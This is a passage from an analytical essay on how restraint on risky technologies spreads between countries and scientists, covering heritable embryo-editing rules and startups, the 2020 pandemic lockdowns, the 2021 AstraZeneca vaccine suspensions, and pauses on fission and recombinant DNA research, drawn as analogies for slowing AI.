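*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), by Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, is the broadest count of national rules. They looked for policies in 106 countries and found relevant ones in 96, counting guidelines and treaties as well as laws. Seventy-five of the 96 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and five of those allowed some exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. Countries agreed much less on laboratory editing, which 23 prohibited and 11 explicitly permitted, while most had no specific policy.

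The count shows strong convergence on pregnancies, but some of it predates CRISPR. The Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, for example, has forbidden heritable changes since 1997 in the countries that ratify it. Two of the four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, though this matters more for their recommendations than for their count. The survey dates from 2020, so it misses later changes such as South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines, which set out conditions for heritable editing. Critics took the guidelines as a sign that the country meant to allow it, although lawyers disagreed about whether existing legislation already prohibited it.

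The United States has no permanent statute against heritable editing, only a rider of about a hundred words, the Aderholt Amendment, which Congress has attached to the annual spending bill since 2015. The rider bars the FDA from spending money to consider any application for a trial that involves editing an embryo. Since a trial cannot lawfully begin until the FDA has received an application, companies cannot legally start one. The rider lapses unless Congress renews it, so a little-noticed change to a spending bill could remove it. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" and bought time for discussion.

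Limits on funding and publication also discourage heritable editing, but they deter academics, who need grants and papers, far more than they deter companies with private investors. For three decades Congress has barred federal funds for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with narrow exceptions, so American laboratories must find private donors or foreign foundations. Journals usually check that a study had ethical approval before they publish it. He Jiankui submitted a paper on the twins to leading journals, and none published it.

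Patent licences bind companies directly. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard holds important CRISPR patents and also licenses base editing and prime editing, a related method that rewrites short stretches of DNA without cutting both strands. A spokeswoman told Undark that the institute's written licences forbid any use for human germline modification. This enforcement is unusual because a private institute can hold a company to the norm through the courts, even in a country whose government has no policy on embryos. But non-profit and government laboratories need no written licence for internal research, and a patent applies only in the countries that granted it and normally expires after twenty years.

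### The startups

In June 2025 around a hundred people, including scientists, investors and would-be parents, met in Berkeley, California, to discuss the future of human reproduction. Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of the company Nucleostream, claimed on a slide that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". He said that with enough money, somebody could implant edited embryos abroad within one or two years. The same month Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, announced that he wanted to invest in embryo editing.

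Armstrong later invested in Preventive, a San Francisco company that announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was another backer and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries in the 2020 survey whose prohibition has exceptions. Preventive says it aims to find out whether editing can be safe enough to correct severe genetic conditions. Its advisers include one of the inventors of prime editing.

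Bootstrap Bio is less cautious. On its website, the company asks why only the smart should have access to smart genes. Its co-founder Chase Denecke has suggested it might run gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules for clinical studies.

*A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (Mullin, 2025) reported that a third company, Manhattan Genomics, took its name from the atomic bomb project and said it would end genetic disease. One of its founders, Cathy Tie, had announced an apparent marriage to He Jiankui and then a breakup earlier that year (Cross, 2026, *Q&A*). The company closed in March 2026. Tie blamed a conflict between the founders and started a successor, Origin Genomics, which promises "responsible" correction of severe inherited diseases. It says it will operate only in the United States, with oversight from an ethics board.

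In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They reaffirmed the call that November, once Preventive's plans were public. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". Like Lanphier and Urnov in 2015, these groups speak for researchers and companies that develop treatments for patients who have already been born. A scandal over edited babies would damage their industry, which gives them a motive to exaggerate the danger but also makes them reliable defenders of the norm, since their interest in it will last.

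The moratorium did not stop any of these companies, but most of them still behave as if the norm matters. Preventive and Origin Genomics talk about safety and severe disease, and Origin Genomics advertises that it is staying in the United States, where the rules do not currently let it start a pregnancy. Finnemore and Sikkink would treat these excuses as evidence of a norm. Berry and Bootstrap Bio offer no such excuse. They do not seem to lose much by this, because they want money and approval from technology investors, some of whom admire people who defy expert consensus. These investors form a second elite with enough money to fund a violation, whereas Hanson writes as though the world had only one.

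The norm's defenders recognize that the first elite's respect still matters. In April 2026 the Hastings Center, a leading bioethics institute, was to host a public debate between Tie and Glenn Cohen, a deputy dean of Harvard Law School. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* asked whether the institute was making embryo editing seem normal, and noted that Tie had boasted to a reporter that startups so young do not usually get such invitations.

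### The Columbia embryos

On 1 June 2026 Egli's laboratory posted *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team targeted three genes. Disabling the first, PCSK9, lowers cholesterol. The other two, HBG1 and HBG2, make the fetal form of haemoglobin, and an edit that keeps them active in adults can relieve sickle cell disease. The embryos had no disease to correct. The team chose the genes because other researchers had already tested editing tools on them.

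When the researchers injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells they examined had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 23% had it in one copy and 16% had no change. The two chromosomes that carry the target genes were intact in all 117 cells they checked from base-edited embryos. Standard CRISPR aimed at the same sites often broke both. About a third of the embryos that received the protein developed normally for several days, and three of those yielded edited stem cell lines. All 19 embryos that received the editor as messenger RNA stopped growing within days, for reasons the team could not fully explain.

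Serious problems remained. Seven of the nine embryos the team could test cell by cell for the PCSK9 edit were mosaics. The guide for the haemoglobin genes also led the editor to the wrong sites, and at the worst of these the editor changed about 37% of the DNA the team read. The guide for PCSK9 caused almost no such errors, so choosing guides carefully should help. Jerabek and colleagues called clinical use premature.

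*Nature* published the study on 9 September, and by then Columbia was presenting it differently. The preprint had reported no large deletions after base editing, but Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reported that some occurred, though much less often than with CRISPR. Egli said that embryos could not currently be edited safely for patients and that he expected the study to discourage attempts. *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), from IOCB Prague, the Czech institute that supported the work, said the goal was to understand DNA repair, not to develop a way of modifying embryos.

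Urnov, who in 2015 had asked scientists to stop, disagreed and told Zimmer that the team was giving the "baby improvers" a how-to manual. He and Egli could both be right, because a careful list of what goes wrong can deter a cautious clinic and also show a determined company which problems to solve. The preprint even proposes remedying mosaicism by editing between about five and twelve hours after fertilisation, before the egg copies its chromosomes.

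Alexis Komor, a base-editing expert in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. If such an agreement existed, it was loose. Egli's own laboratory had published CRISPR experiments on embryos in 2020. *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) had reported base editing in China nine years before the Columbia work. Later in June 2026, a group led from Cambridge published a study that used base editing to find out what a gene called NANOG does in early development. Its main funder was Wellcome, a medical charity, with help from Britain's Medical Research Council, according to the University of Cambridge (2026). None of these teams started a pregnancy, so none broke the core norm.

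The Columbia work is different because its next stage will be supported by Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height and intelligence, Zimmer reported. The preprint's listed funders were foundations in Prague and New York, a Korean public fund and another embryo-testing company, Genomic Prediction. Nucleus was not among them, but Nathan Treff, who co-wrote the preprint, is now its chief clinical officer. Nucleus told Zimmer that it saw itself as a natural route for bringing such technologies into clinics, as part of a "Genetic Optimization" service. Because federal money is unavailable, the researchers depend on sponsors like Nucleus, so a funding rule meant to protect embryos has made commercial influence more likely.

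### Who would gain from edited embryos?

The case for editing embryos starts with cost. Treating an inherited disease in a living patient requires getting an editor into enormous numbers of cells and often costs millions of dollars. It can also be dangerous. In 2022, a 27-year-old man died from an immune reaction to the virus that carried his treatment. Lucas Harrington, co-founder of Preventive, has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. He argued in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that it is easier to correct a few cells before a disease has done any damage. A successful edit would also spare the child's descendants the disease.

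Critics reply that hardly anybody needs heritable genome editing. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Testing fails only when every embryo will inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described in Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve such couples, and judged even this figure too high. The 2020 commission estimated that India might have up to 200 couples who would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia. It thought there could be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose children would all have sickle cell disease, but few of them could afford any fertility treatment.

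These figures count only couples with no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises Preventive, points to a larger group. A woman who produces only a few eggs may, by bad luck, have only affected embryos, and repairing one could save her many rounds of treatment. But clinics can test an embryo only after several days, whereas current methods edit it on the first day, so a doctor would have to edit healthy embryos along with the affected ones. Amato compares this to giving preventive drugs to healthy people at high risk of HIV. The comparison is weak while editing produces mosaics, because the healthy embryos would bear a risk for no benefit. Columbia plans to test editing on embryos of about a hundred cells, which clinics can already screen. Her argument would be much stronger if that worked.

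So far, observing the norm has meant giving up very little, as with the norm against cloning. Berry's slide was right that the market is tiny if disease is the only purpose. The market for enhancement would be much larger, but enhancement is what the tools do worst. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence, and Egli thinks the limit for a single embryo may be three to five edits. Some enthusiasts are prepared to wait. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the group that convened the Berkeley meeting, told Undark that AI would probably destroy the world and that a more intelligent next generation might have a better chance of preventing this.

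Public opinion would not necessarily prevent heritable genome editing. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in all of them approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. Yet majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the answers seem to depend heavily on the question.

If enhancement worked, restraint would become hard for parents in a way it has never been for governments. Hurlbut expects that many customers would edit their children reluctantly, because other people were editing theirs and refusing had begun to look irresponsible.

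## Pandemic policy in 2020 and 2021: fast convergence without an agreement

Governments gave up very little by forbidding cloning and heritable genome editing, but they gave up a great deal in March 2020, when they closed schools, shut workplaces and stopped people from travelling to slow the spread of COVID-19. Nearly all of them did so within a few weeks of one another, although no treaty required it. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (Oswald, Suchak and Malleson, 2023) reports that the share of countries with stringent measures rose from about 8% on 1 March to more than 90% by the end of the month.

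Policies usually take years or decades to spread between countries. Shen and Vega (2025) point out in *Diffusion by Leadership* that hospital financing reforms took eighteen years to spread across the rich countries. But during the pandemic, by their count, 140 countries closed their schools within a month of the first country to do so, and 13 countries closed theirs before finding a single case.

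Lockdowns are Hanson's most dramatic example of elites changing their minds together, and researchers know what each government did on each day, so they can test whether governments copied one another. The comparison with slowing AI is imperfect, because a lockdown is not a technology and a government that orders one is acting rather than holding back.

### Did governments copy one another?

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It tracks five nationwide policies: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement inside the country and running public information campaigns. Four of the five spread to about 80% of the countries within two weeks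 in March.

To find out why, they used an event history model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which countries adopt a policy. They measured time from each country's first confirmed case. Each earlier adoption in a country's region was associated with a 32% higher rate of adoption. The country's own COVID-19 death rate was a poor predictor, and using confirmed cases instead did not change the main results. More democratic countries acted a little later but responded more strongly to what their neighbours had done.

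Sebhatu and colleagues concluded that governments had mostly followed one another instead of judging their own needs, but their results are more mixed. Densely populated countries acted much sooner, and each additional hospital bed per thousand people was associated with an adoption rate about 30% lower. A sensible government acting alone would do the same, because a virus spreads faster in crowded places and a country with spare beds can wait more safely.

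Counting earlier adopters can also mislead. The count can only rise, and it rose fastest in mid-March, so anything else that alarmed every government at that time could look like copying. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March. On 16 March Imperial College London released a simulation study, widely cited by politicians, that recommended social distancing for whole populations along with school closures. Sebhatu and colleagues partly dealt with this problem. Their main results held when they allowed for the WHO's announcement, and adoptions in a country's own region predicted its behaviour better than adoptions across the whole OECD. But neighbouring countries also share outbreaks, so an Austrian minister who saw hospitals in northern Italy overflowing had good reason to act, whatever the Italian government was doing.

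Two other findings are harder to explain by a shared threat. Georgia Tech's *Matisoff Co-Authors Article on Why Covid-19 Policies Change* reports that Daniel Matisoff and two co-authors found that countries were influenced by peers and by countries with similar languages. Language affects which foreign news people read much more than it affects where a virus spreads, although people also travel more between countries that share a language.

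In *Decision-Making in the Dark*, Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025) followed the OECD countries day by day until March 2022 and found that they still responded to their neighbours' restrictions long after the first panic. One of the three described the size of the effect in *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an article for the free-market foundation ECAEF. An unusually large rise in the strictness of neighbours' restrictions affected a country's own restrictions about twice as much as an equally unusual rise in its own deaths. Governments also copied the nearest countries whether or not those countries had controlled the virus well, so they do not seem to have been learning from success.

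Oswald and colleagues simulated 164 countries in which each government looked only at what governments close to it in income, level of democracy and location had done, and ignored its own case numbers. The simulated lockdowns spread at roughly the same pace as the real ones. Copying alone could therefore have produced the pattern, but this is weak evidence that it did, because many other processes also start slowly, speed up and level off once few countries remain without a lockdown.

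### Advice that governments followed and advice they ignored

To better separate copying from shared information, Shen and Vega compared the spread of restrictions the WHO recommended with the spread of those it advised against. By early March the WHO had recommended that countries with outbreaks prepare to close schools and workplaces and suspend large gatherings. Since January it had also repeatedly told governments not to restrict international travel, arguing that this did little good and could delay medical help.

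Within five days of the World Health Organization's pandemic declaration on 11 March 2020, 31 countries had closed their schools and 46 had cancelled public events. More countries adopted these policies in those five days than had done so earlier in the year. The declaration had no measurable effect on travel restrictions, but these spread anyway, and imitation was an especially strong predictor of them. If governments had only been responding to the same information in the same way, they would probably have hesitated over travel bans, because the WHO, the most respected source of information, advised against them.

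School closures are weaker evidence of copying. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that many national pandemic plans already included them, so several countries could have closed their schools at the same time by following their own plans. The plans did not include closing borders, but governments have long shut out travellers during epidemics, and some probably did so out of habit.

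Law made surprisingly little difference. On 30 January the WHO issued its formal emergency alert, which carries legal duties under the International Health Regulations, and few countries did anything. The word "pandemic" has no legal meaning in those regulations, yet a rush of new restrictions followed the March declaration. The regulations also forbid governments to restrict international travel when they have reasonable alternatives, but this deterred few of them. Shen and Vega think the WHO succeeded in March because governments trusted it. That may be right, but their test only shows that countries acted faster during those five days, and governments were watching other things besides the WHO that week. Shen and Vega do not claim that the WHO was the main cause.

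I think governments acted because they faced a shared threat, and that copying explains much of why such different countries acted in the same fortnight. The evidence for copying is strongest where governments took measures that their own situation did not require or their expert advisers did not recommend.

### The AstraZeneca suspensions

A smaller episode a year later shows copying more clearly. In March 2021 many European governments stopped using the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, although their shared regulator advised them to keep using it.

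On 8 March 2021, Austria stopped using one batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine following the death of a 49-year-old nurse days after her injection. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg suspended the same batch (The Local, *Which countries in Europe have suspended AstraZeneca vaccinations?*, 2021). On 11 March, Denmark became the first country to suspend the vaccine completely, following reports of blood clots and one death. Norway and Iceland did the same that day.

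The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, replied in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* that nothing so far indicated that the vaccine had caused these conditions, and that countries could keep using the vaccine during the investigation. Bulgaria suspended it on Friday anyway, because of a death that an autopsy did not link to the vaccine. Ireland and the Netherlands followed on Sunday 14 March.

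That Sunday the French prime minister, Jean Castex, said France had found no reason to stop using the vaccine and warned of the danger of leaving people unprotected. On Monday Germany suspended it. Its regulator, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, wanted to investigate new reports of clots in the veins of the brain, and the health minister, Jens Spahn, called the decision "professional, not political", according to DW's *Germany suspends use of AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). Soon afterwards President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would suspend the vaccine too. Italy did the same after its health minister talked to ministers in Germany, France and Spain. Spain, Portugal and Slovenia also stopped that day.

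Sweden had argued that the data showed no link, but it too suspended the vaccine on Tuesday 16 March. By then 17 EU members had suspended the vaccine or at least one batch of it, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Britain, Poland and the Czech Republic kept using it. The European Medicines Agency repeated that day that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The European Medicines Agency finished its preliminary review on Thursday 18 March. It had examined 25 cases of two rare and dangerous kinds of clotting among the roughly 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area who had received the vaccine. It concluded that a link was possible but unproven, and that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. Germany, France and several other countries lifted their suspensions the same day, and Germany and Italy were using it again on Friday. France's health regulator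 recommended it only for people over 55, according to a news report carried by London South East. Denmark and Norway never resumed using it.

France's reversal is the best evidence of copying. By Monday evening, if France had kept using the vaccine, it would have been the only one of the EU's four largest countries still doing so. Germany's new reports of brain clots were also real information and might have changed a cautious government's mind, but the European agency, which was collecting such reports from all its members, did not change its advice.

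The reason is probably the fear of blame that Hanson describes. If a young woman in Lyon had died of a clot after Germany stopped, her death would have been widely publicised, and people would have asked why France had not stopped too.

However, copying the cautious countries was reasonable, and the risk Denmark had noticed was real. In April the European Medicines Agency reported a possible link between the vaccine and very rare blood clots combined with low platelets. It had reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, from an area where about 25 million people had received the vaccine. It still thought the benefits outweighed the risks overall. But the risk seemed to matter more for younger people, who had less to fear from COVID-19, and many countries soon reserved the vaccine for older people.

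### What the pause cost

The direct delay was short. Rappler reported that Italy had to postpone about 200,000 injections. The greater worry was that people would stop trusting vaccines. Before the end of March, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) warned in *Interrupting vaccination policies*, a modelling study of France and Italy, that such pauses could cause many deaths.

Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared vaccine uptake in 19 countries that paused use of the vaccine with uptake in 9 that did not, before and after the pause. First-dose uptake of all COVID-19 vaccines fell by 0.52% in the countries that paused, relative to the others, and uptake of both doses fell by 1.49%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Jain and Lorgelly left out Denmark and Norway, where the suspension became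 permanent.

Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, used weekly surveys of more than 35,000 people in the EU. The share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions. The increase was concentrated among people with little trust in science, while people with high trust hardly reacted. Most of the increase soon disappeared.

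These results are compatible, because a brief scare might not stop many people from eventually getting vaccinated. But Jain and Lorgelly's comparison may miss part of the damage. Another study, described by Carrieri and colleagues, found that people became more hesitant partly in response to bans in other countries. If Germany's pause made Poles less confident, Poland was a poor example of what would have happened without a pause. Overall, the suspensions seem to have done modest harm, much less than many experts feared.

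### Options that almost everyone refused

Governments also agreed on what not to try. In 2020 Hanson complained on Overcoming Bias that authorities everywhere had rejected three unusual ideas and would not allow even small experiments with them. The first was variolation, deliberately giving people a small dose of the virus in the hope that they will have a mild illness and become immune. The second was using cheap, fast tests that were less reliable than laboratory ones. The third was the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

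An ordinary vaccine trial needs thousands of participants, because researchers must wait for enough of them to catch the disease in daily life. A challenge trial can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers with far fewer people and much less waiting. With the pandemic killing thousands of people a day, even a small gain in speed could have saved many lives. That makes holding back on challenge trials a more impressive example of convergent restraint than holding back on cloning, which hardly anybody wanted.

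Britain became the exception in 2021, when researchers there deliberately infected volunteers with the virus. By then health services were already vaccinating millions of people, so the trial came too late to speed up the first vaccines. We also can't infer from it what would have happened to a government that allowed such a trial in the spring of 2020, when the norm was strongest and a success would have been most valuable.

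Fear of blame can explain both the lockdowns and the refusal of challenge trials. A government that kept its schools open when its neighbours closed theirs would have been blamed for the deaths that followed. Governments would also have been blamed if a healthy 20-year-old had died after being deliberately infected in a trial they allowed, but nobody would have blamed them for a vaccine that came a few months later. But doctors in early 2020 also had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became badly ill, which was an ordinary ethical reason to refuse. Ethics committees in many countries could have refused independently for that reason.

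Some of the refusals on Hanson's list were short. Cheap rapid tests, for example, became common in many countries once the tests had improved and the pandemic had dragged on.

### Why people accepted the cost

In 2020, unlike in either of the biotechnology cases, governments imposed large sacrifices on their own citizens, and in Europe the citizens mostly approved. In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer describe a "rally around the flag" effect, in which voters support whoever is in office during a crisis. Few parliaments debated the restrictions much, and opposition parties such as the German Greens supported them. People who publicly doubted the restrictions were usually outside the political mainstream.

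This is surprising because the sacrifices were so uneven. The virus was most dangerous to old and ill people, while the restrictions did the most harm to families with children and people who worked face to face with customers. Most governments reduced the harm by paying businesses and workers, largely with borrowed money. Without those payments, people would probably have stopped consenting to the restrictions much sooner.

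The danger was also easy to see. Most governments had cases at home when they acted. Shen and Vega count 41 countries that adopted at least one of the policies they studied before finding a case, but even their governments could see people dying abroad and expect the same at home within weeks. Nobody had to rely on a theoretical argument about a harm that had never happened.

A lockdown also protected the country that imposed it, whatever other countries did, so a government could accept the disruption without trusting its rivals to do the same. Restraint on a technology that could endanger everybody is very different, because a country that holds back alone makes the full sacrifice and may become little safer. Governments showed in March 2020 that they can accept drastic measures almost overnight, but this doesn't show that they would do so when the measures only work if other governments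 take them too.

### How the common policy came apart

Sweden never fully joined in and kept its restrictions comparatively light, while Denmark, Finland and Norway, which have similar institutions, chose quite different policies. If Hanson is right about blame, Sweden's government took an enormous political risk. But Plümper and Neumayer report that European governments gained popularity during the first wave whatever policies they chose, and largely regardless of how strict those were. Ministers who copied their neighbours for fear of the voters may have had less to fear than they thought, although they could hardly have known it in March. A year later, Sweden followed Denmark's decision on vaccines after only five days.

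The common policy held despite one defector in the spring of 2020, but weakened later that year as people learned more and grew tired. Plümper and Neumayer compared 26 European democracies and found that ordinary politics explained almost nothing about the strictness of the first lockdowns, but began to matter in the waves from autumn 2020 to spring 2021. In these later waves, for instance, restrictions were stricter where the prime minister's party was further to the right and looser where more parties were in the government.

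They give two reasons for the change. Governments and opposition parties had discovered that no single policy was best and that countries could manage the pandemic in different ways. Voters had also begun to dislike the restrictions as the economic and social damage became clearer. People could now argue against a particular measure without seeming utterly irresponsible, which had not been possible in March 2020. That earlier pressure on dissenters made the early agreement resemble a norm rather than a coincidence.

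Curini and colleagues found that countries tended to follow their neighbours in tightening restrictions, but they detected no effect when neighbours loosened them. Sebhatu and colleagues had expected governments to copy one another when lifting restrictions too. The question is not completely settled, because the earlier study by Matisoff and his co-authors, which covered only 2020, found that peers also influenced decisions to drop social distancing. But Curini's longer study covers several waves, and its result makes sense if governments fear blame. A minister who reopens schools because another country has done so will still be blamed at home if infections rise.

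The ECAEF article gives three further reasons: emergency committees and newly famous experts had an interest in keeping the emergency going, people overestimated the danger of reopening, and leaders who had defended strict rules did not want to look inconsistent. The foundation that published the article is generally hostile to government intervention, and these explanations are less well supported than the statistical result. But they fit one of the article's examples. In the winter of 2020–21, Switzerland reopened its ski resorts because it trusted its ability to handle a surge, while Italy, which had less confidence in its administration, kept its resorts closed.

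The way authorities lifted lockdowns counts against Hanson's claim that they all change course together when elites change their minds. They imposed lockdowns together within weeks, but lifted them separately and much more slowly. A norm of caution may therefore last longer than his account implies, at least while officials expect more blame for relaxing it than for keeping it.

Vaccines and milder variants of the virus eventually gave governments a respectable reason to lift restrictions. China then became the outlier. In February 2020 a joint mission of Chinese and WHO experts had praised its lockdowns, and other governments had adopted parts of the approach. After 2021 most of the world learned to live with the virus, while China kept its "zero-Covid" policy of stamping out every outbreak. The example of other countries was not enough to change this policy, which China abandoned only after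 the costs had mounted and people had protested in the streets.

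## Pauses called by scientists: nuclear fission, recombinant DNA and mirror life

Scientists have a few times tried to restrain a technology themselves, before politicians took much interest in it. Physicists tried to keep quiet about nuclear fission in 1939, biologists put off some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and since 2024 another group of biologists has been asking everyone not to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules. For about a year from January 2012, influenza researchers also stopped trying to make bird flu more contagious, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld new funding for such experiments.

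### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, fled from the Nazis to England in 1933 and began to wonder how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if an atom gave off two neutrons when hit by one, each could set off another atom, and the reaction might grow into an enormous explosion. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late. Leading British physicists were not interested. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and some suspected he wanted to make money from the patent.

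In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard, by now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Each man thought he was the cautious one, because Fermi took caution to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it would happen and preparing for it.

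On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team he suspected of doing the crucial experiment. He said physicists in New York might want to stop publication, and that he would cable if they agreed to. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold the papers back. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United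 States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

Joliot refused. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to a single letter in an American journal, but Weart found several motives in the surviving papers and interviews. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team expected nuclear power stations long before nuclear bombs, and they needed to publish first to raise money for the work. A mistaken news report had led them to think the important results were already leaking out in America. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They might have taken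 it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

The French believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to detect these neutrons, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. An agreement between the two laboratories would have been enough for a while. The attempt failed partly because the French overestimated how many rivals they had.

On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research programmes.

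When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, which was still neutral, Szilard held back his paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. A government committee left any censorship to the physicists. In the spring of 1940, Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to conceal the finding, but complied when a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request. German scientists later concluded from faulty measurements that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, a much scarcer material that they never got enough of.

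In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a finding that was an important step towards plutonium, without noticing its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then begun asking journal editors to let a committee of physicists check papers on fission before publication. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published on the subject, without government help. Breit promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so his scheme protected scientists' credit much as the 1939 plan had. The main difference from 1939 was that German troops were now overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier.

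However, the physicists withheld only their publications and continued the research. Szilard himself had worked with Albert Einstein in 1939 to get the American government involved. Secrecy became easy once the war began, because physicists no longer needed the other side's cooperation to keep secrets from it. The war also ended any chance of both sides agreeing not to build the bomb.

The secrecy also led Soviet scientists to suspect that the West was building a bomb. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and no American scientist responded. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, later said that this lack of response had helped to convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way, according to JF Ptak Science Books. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that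 articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from recent foreign journals, according to a profile on Scientific Russia. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too.

Flerov's letter was probably not decisive. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, explains that Soviet intelligence had been reporting on the British and American efforts since shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. But Flerov had worked out much the same thing from a few journals. A laboratory that has stopped work looks the same to a foreign observer as one that has gone secret, so a silent pause can alarm a rival as much as an arms programme. If scientists want their restraint to reassure anyone, they have to announce it and probably let others check it.

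### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to the early 1980s

The biologists who stopped work in 1974 did so in public. Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that researchers have joined together. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed a fairly simple way to put foreign DNA into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do it. Worried scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy asked Berg to help.

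In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment until the hazards were better understood. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry. The group urged caution about splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask scientists to put off that work. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to consider writing guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

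As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause. The scientists who called for it could not enforce it, but they included the people who had developed the method and were giving up their own lead. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of those depended on a handful of public funders. Britain's Medical Research Council also told its scientists to hold off. Waiting was easier to accept because a meeting within months would decide what to do next.

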